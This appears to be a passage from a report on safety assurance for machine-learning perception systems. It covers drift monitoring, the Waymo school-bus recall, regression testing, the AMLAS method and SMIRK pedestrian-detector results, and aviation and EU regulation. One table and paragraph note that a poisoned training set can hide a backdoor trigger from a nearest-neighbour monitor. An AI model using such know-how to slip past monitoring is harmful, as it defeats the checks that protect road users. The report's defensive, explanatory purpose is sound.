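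Engineers could require three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, a false alarm would then occur only about once every 28 hours, and the monitor would still catch 86 per cent of unfamiliar scenes that lasted three images. But successive images are nearly identical, so an error on one image will often repeat on the next two. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

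False alarms do less harm if the monitor only marks images for people to review later, because they waste reviewers' time but don't make the car brake.

### Testing for a gradual change

A distribution shift may be invisible in any single image. If a city gets darker as winter approaches, each night-time picture looks familiar, but there are more of them. Engineers can look for such changes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples:

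1. They choose a quantity to compare, such as brightness, the detector's confidence or the distance to the nearest training images.
2. They take n images from the original test data and m from last month's driving. Using one image per drive makes the images closer to independent.
3. For each possible value, they calculate the fraction of each sample at or below it. The largest gap between the two fractions is D.
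4. They report a shift if D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). Two samples from the same conditions would exceed this limit about 5 per cent of the time.

With 1,000 images in each sample, the limit is 0.061. If 20 per cent of the test images but 31 per cent of last month's are below some brightness level, D is at least 0.11, which is above the limit, so the test indicates a shift.

Engineers who test 20 quantities every month should expect about one false report a month, unless they raise the limit to about 0.082 to allow for the number of tests. If each sample contains a million images, the limit falls to 0.002, and the test will flag differences far too small to matter. Even a large shift may be harmless, so the engineers still have to label some of the new images and count the misses.

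### Faults that monitors miss

Monitors are good at noticing that a camera is dirty or that a car has moved somewhere foggier. They are much worse at noticing the faults in this table:

| Fault | What the monitors would probably show | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No wheelchair users labelled in the training data | Familiar images and a confident answer | Disagreement with a laser scanner, or people reviewing random images |
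| Backdoor | Nothing until someone uses the trigger, and perhaps nothing then | Disagreement with another sensor, or investigation of an incident |
| Recall down from 95 to 94 per cent in all conditions | Slightly different scores, within the usual variation | Thousands of labelled images, or comparison with the tested model |

The training images included the wheelchair users, but without bounding boxes around them. A nearest-neighbour monitor would therefore find similar images and raise no alarm. It can also miss a backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the monitor's reference images include the trigger, so a new image containing the trigger may resemble them.

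A small, uniform drop in performance is hard to distinguish from chance. A detector that finds 95 per cent of pedestrians will usually find between 936 and 964 out of 1,000, and one that finds 94 per cent will find about 940, which is within that range. Engineers would need to label about 3,100 pedestrians to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop. Noisy evaluations were also part of the reason Anthropic was slow to find its compiler bug in 2025. Engineers can detect much smaller changes by running the same stored images through the deployed model and the tested model and comparing the outputs, but this only reveals faults caused by changes in the software, not by changes in the world.

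### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one cause. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo does not specify whether the prediction method was a trained model, or whether the change was to data or to code, so we can't classify the fault as a data fault or a code fault.

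An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have helped, because the cars often recognised the bus and slowed or stopped before driving on. People found the problem by looking at outcomes. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first event that the company later linked to the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned from the media about an incident in Atlanta on the same date. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, noted that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and that other incidents were likely.

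Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. They changed the software so that a car no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had its own evidence, because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The camera company's software flags possible violations, its staff review them, and the police make the final decision. The district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email in which the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars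 caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's general counsel, in a memo of 20 November, counted five violations since Waymo's letter about the update on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, since the rollout continued until 17 November. But the old software can't explain four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, the district also lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

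NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The human assistant made the immediate mistake, which doesn't match the fault in the recall report, although the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

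There may also have been other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. The recall report does not account for any that may have happened before the August release.

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Austin's police replied that about 98 per cent of the drivers they cited did not receive a second citation. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives its whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person does. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's violations fell from 19 in about three months to five in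 the next two months, which suggests some improvement, but the counts are small and the second period included the Christmas holidays.

The fix did not end the violations. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, but also the start of a new school year.

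### Tracing a fault to its source

To find out why a car passed a stopped school bus, investigators need records that the developers decided to keep long before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software and hardware version, the time and location of each incident, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it. It asked for the video to be shown alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, and for a record of any remote assistance. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and asked Waymo to list every relevant design change since March 2020, with the versions before and after each one.

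With such records, engineers can work backwards:

1. They replay the recorded sensor data through the version that was in the car, to confirm that it makes the same decision.
2. They replay it through older versions to find the first one that fails. If every later version also fails, they can halve the range each time, so 64 versions take only six replays.
3. They list what changed in that version, including the code, training data, settings, toolkits and compiler.
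4. If the weights changed, they retrieve the exact dataset and look for missing or mislabelled examples of the scene.
5. They reverse one change at a time and retrain with several random seeds, to rule out chance differences.

A replay becomes less reliable once the new software version acts differently from the car in the recorded drive. If the new version makes the car wait where it originally drove on, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have detected next, and engineers need a simulator to continue. Finding the first version that failed may not identify the underlying fault. Waymo's August release changed the predictions, but the cars drove on because of how an older feature used them.

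### Why a retrained model needs fresh evidence

Dstl advises developers to test again whenever they change the data, the algorithm or the hardware. A better average score is not enough, because it can hide worse results for one group. Suppose a detector finds 9,500 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, including 190 of the 200 wheelchair users. After retraining, it finds 200 people it had missed before but misses 150 it had found, so its total rises to 9,550. If all 150 are wheelchair users and none of the newly found people are, it now finds only 40 of the 200 wheelchair users.

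Regression tests check that whatever worked before a change still works after it. Engineers compare the old and new models person by person, instead of just comparing overall scores, and inspect the cases where the new model misses someone the old one detected. They can also turn each past incident into a permanent test.

These tests matter most in fleet learning, where cars send back recordings, engineers label them and retrain the model, and every car receives the retrained model. One update can remove a fault from the whole fleet or introduce one across it. Waymo estimated that all the vehicles in its recall had the defect.

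The choice of recordings can leave old faults in place. If cars send back only scenes with alarms or hard braking, they will send nothing about a person the system never detected, so engineers should also collect some recordings at random. If engineers train the model on a recording of an incident, they also need to test it on similar scenes. For an incident involving a bus, these could include buses with different lights seen from different angles.

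Developers can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but does not control the car, and look for disagreements with the current version. Next, they can release it to a few cars before the rest of the fleet. Gathering enough evidence can be slow for rare situations. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and no failures. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, said that its cars had thousands of such encounters a week. If the fleet had 3,000 a week, 5 per cent of the cars would take 20 weeks to reach that number.

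Until a fault is fixed, a developer can keep its cars out of the conditions in which they fail, without needing a new model. Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars mishandled freeway construction zones, until it could find and address the causes (Waymo, 2026). It had earlier refused Austin's request to stop operating while children were travelling on school buses.

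## What do assurance methods and regulators ask for, and who has met it?

Evidence about data, training, toolkits and monitoring will persuade an assessor only if somebody arranges it into an argument. AMLAS, the University of York's method, does this in six stages. Borg and colleagues followed all six for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian detector, and produced 34 artefacts, from requirements to test logs:

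| AMLAS stage | What developers have to show | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable limits express those requirements correctly | Limits on misses, false detections, position errors and speed |
| 3. Data | That the data suit the limits | 5,028 scripted scenes |
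| 4. Learning | That the design and training choices were sound | A development log and an internal test |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets the limits on data its developers never used | An independent test on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | That the component still works inside the whole system | 38 simulated encounters, plus repeats with slightly altered settings |

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developers finish each stage by filling in a template for one part of the argument. The argument is a diagram in which large claims branch into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. The stages run alongside development, and after a failed test in stage 5 the team may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

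SMIRK's top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements on the roads it was designed for. The argument below it has one branch for development and one for deployment. In the development branch, the team has to show that limits such as "miss at most 7 per cent" are right and that the model meets each one. Test results directly support the claim that the model meets the limits, and the arguments about data and training give reasons to trust those results.

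Hawkins and colleagues state openly that the whole structure depends on the system's safety requirements being right to begin with. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify those requirements. A team that forgot about people crossing away from a crosswalk, as Uber's did, could complete all six stages and still have that gap in its requirements.

### SMIRK's results

Borg and colleagues deliberately limited SMIRK to easy conditions: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It is not designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road, which presumably excludes wheelchair users.

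The simulator had eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. A script moved each figure through 616 scenes at different speeds, angles and distances. It also sent plain shapes such as cones and cubes across the road in 100 scenes, to see whether the car would brake for them. The team trained the model on three of the adults and used two others for its internal test. It kept a businesswoman, the boy and the road worker for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model carried out that verification.

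SMIRK also checks whether each detection looks familiar. A second network compresses the part of the image around the detected object, then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. SMIRK then ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

The final verification gave these results:

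| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check, the detector produced twice as many false detections as its requirements allowed. The check fixed this and rejected every plain shape, but it made the other three results worse.

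Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. The result in the last row passes only because they compared it with a limit of 3 per cent, whereas the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. One of the two limits must be a mistake. If it is the 3 per cent, SMIRK did not meet that requirement.

The results for individual figures show a second problem. The familiarity check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker. If he and the businesswoman appear equally often at that distance, as they do in the data as a whole, then SMIRK misses him in about 9 per cent of close images and meets the 7 per cent limit only on average across figures. One likely reason is that the check was trained on just three adults, none of them dressed for road work. Borg and colleagues analyse the child separately as the most troublesome case, but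 within 80 metres SMIRK missed him in only 0.6 per cent of images.

For the system tests, the team chose 25 pedestrian encounters from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, enough to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK brake. SMIRK also braked for the road worker in all four encounters where he appeared, but four are too few to settle whether the missed images matter.

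Borg and colleagues admit several other gaps:

- Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a script puts it there, so the detector has seen very few things that are not pedestrians.
- All the pedestrians have the same radar signature.
- With the familiarity check, SMIRK missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.
- The check is unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range.
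- The case does not cover deliberate attacks.

The companies involved were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The team therefore removed most of the record of who contributed what, which an assessor of a real car would want, and accepted that removing it weakened the work.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Critics say that people who write assurance cases tend to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. *CoDefeater* (2024) warns that concentrating on proving a claim can introduce confirmation bias, and cites the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

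SMIRK shows how this can happen even in careful work. AMLAS requires a log of the component's erroneous behaviour, and SMIRK's log covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and close objects. It does not mention the road worker, although the published tables include results for him.

One reply is to make the search for objections part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that assurance cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. It proposes that people writing a case search for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a claim, and record how they answered each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the road worker's 9 per cent. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim,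 such as the mismatch between the 1 and 3 per cent limits. The paper adds that safety engineers already question their own arguments but often don't write this down.

A list of defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can fill a case with superficial, easily answered objections and manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous. It recommends recording the reasoning behind each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check the decision. This makes a biased case easier to expose, but only if a reviewer is willing to check the recorded reasoning.

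### Aviation's W-shaped process

Aviation engineers traditionally describe development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of each part and finally of the whole aircraft. For machine learning, EASA and the committee behind the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 add a second V, which makes a W:

1. Going down, engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the data and the model, prepare the data and train the model.
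2. Going up, they verify the trained model against those requirements.
3. Going down again, they turn the verified model into airborne software and hardware, mostly under existing rules.
4. Going up again, they test it on the aircraft's computer and in the complete system.

The middle peak of the W is a trained model that has passed its tests. Engineers must preserve its behaviour from then on, so EASA has an objective, LM-06, on changes such as quantisation. Learning assurance, EASA's term for finding and correcting errors in the learning process, covers the first V. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also requires that engineers and pilots can understand the model's outputs well enough for their roles, and that the system records data for monitoring and accident investigation.

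EASA will at first accept only models that learn from labelled data before entering service, and only in components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B. If such a model failed, the effects should be no worse than "major". An aircraft component whose failure could easily kill people, as SMIRK's could, would not be eligible.

### Rules still in draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and EASA hopes to extend the approach to other areas. It was still a proposal when EASA presented it to aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA had also published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June.

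ED-324/ARP6983 is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's WG-114 committee still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. Engineers will not be able to use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, so guidance for drone controllers that learn from rewards will come later.

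### Process or finished model?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products, whereas EASA wrote general guidance first and is now applying it to products. The FAA takes each product through its existing rules and settles new questions in documents called issue papers.

The two agencies also emphasise different evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. It expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

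| Characteristic | What it means for a model |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended conditions |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be on new inputs |
| Level of confidence | How good a given output is, as a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
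| Data completeness | Whether data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

There are good reasons for both emphases. Tests of the finished model can reveal differences among the 50 image classifiers, which came from one training process and had nearly equal standard scores. Tests would miss a labelling mistake shared by the training and test data, but evidence about the process can expose it.

The two sets of demands overlap, since EASA also requires tests of the finished model and the FAA's sixth characteristic is about data. Even so, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for three companies that would have to do this extra work, so they have an interest in a common standard, but duplicating the paperwork would not make aircraft safer.

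### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest case of a developer satisfying a regulator is a very modest function, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose the function because little could go wrong. It only gives advice, so it is at the lowest level, D.

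Collins first gave the FAA a paper with three kinds of evidence:

- The design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate.
- The datasets, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings.
- Test results for the trained model's accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA made no concession for the network being only part of a larger piece of software.

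An approved issue paper settles what an applicant has to show, but it is not approval of the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report that the FAA has since approved equipment containing the network. The case is also easier than most, because the older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input.

Europe's record is similar. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper lists only guidance, proposed rules and research, with no approved product. In the paper, EASA also cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. That matters for functions like the Collins adviser, whose low criticality depends on a pilot who can reject bad advice.

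### A runway system at the highest level

In July 2026, the FAA published a study of a much harder case, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). It examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The study assumes level A because a failure could be catastrophic. It is not FAA policy.

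In the design, cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues organise the argument around three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards for software such as this:

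- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely express what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot sort its weights into required and unrequired ones. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a safeguard against each one, either in the component or further along the system. They acknowledge that proving such a list complete is hard.

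The network in the study is an existing research model. It was trained on 179,327 flight simulator images of one runway. Each image was shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. On test images, the network's average squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 by day. A version trained only on afternoon images had an error of 68.9 at night.

As the main safeguard, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would catch a fault that affects each network differently. But if all three networks were trained on the same data, they could produce the same error at night, and their estimates would then agree. The training images also came only from a camera on the right wing, while two of the three cameras in the design are elsewhere.

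Paul and colleagues present the structure of an argument but not the evidence to complete it. They leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether the data are representative, and how to detect failures in flight. A developer would need answers to all three before seeking approval at level A.

### Cars, defence and EU law

Outside aviation, three documents set out duties for developers. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is guidance for road vehicles that extends the existing safety standards to AI. JSP 936 (2024) is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, which its own teams have to follow. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is law, but it covers only data, so the table adds related duties from elsewhere in the Act:

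| | Data | Algorithm | Toolkits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Set safety requirements for each dataset, check the data against them and maintain the dataset afterwards | Derive safety requirements for the AI system and justify the choice of technology and design | Establish confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop the model |
| **JSP 936** | Manage data throughout the system's life and show that they suit the intended use | Justify and record design decisions, then test the result | Control the risks through general requirements on quality, security and suppliers |
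| **EU AI Act** | Article 10: use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; record their origin and preparation; look for biases and gaps | Not in Article 10; technical documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system optimises | Not in Article 10; documentation must describe any third-party tools and pretrained models, and Article 15 requires protection against poisoning |

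The documents set broadly similar duties on data, and these are close to the four York criteria. They differ most on toolkits, since only ISO/PAS 8800 treats confidence in development tools as a separate subject. A developer could meet every duty in Article 10 while using a training library that averages the loss incorrectly.

Article 10 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments first proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

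Neither date applies directly to a self-driving car or an aircraft. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards this for aviation. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military use.
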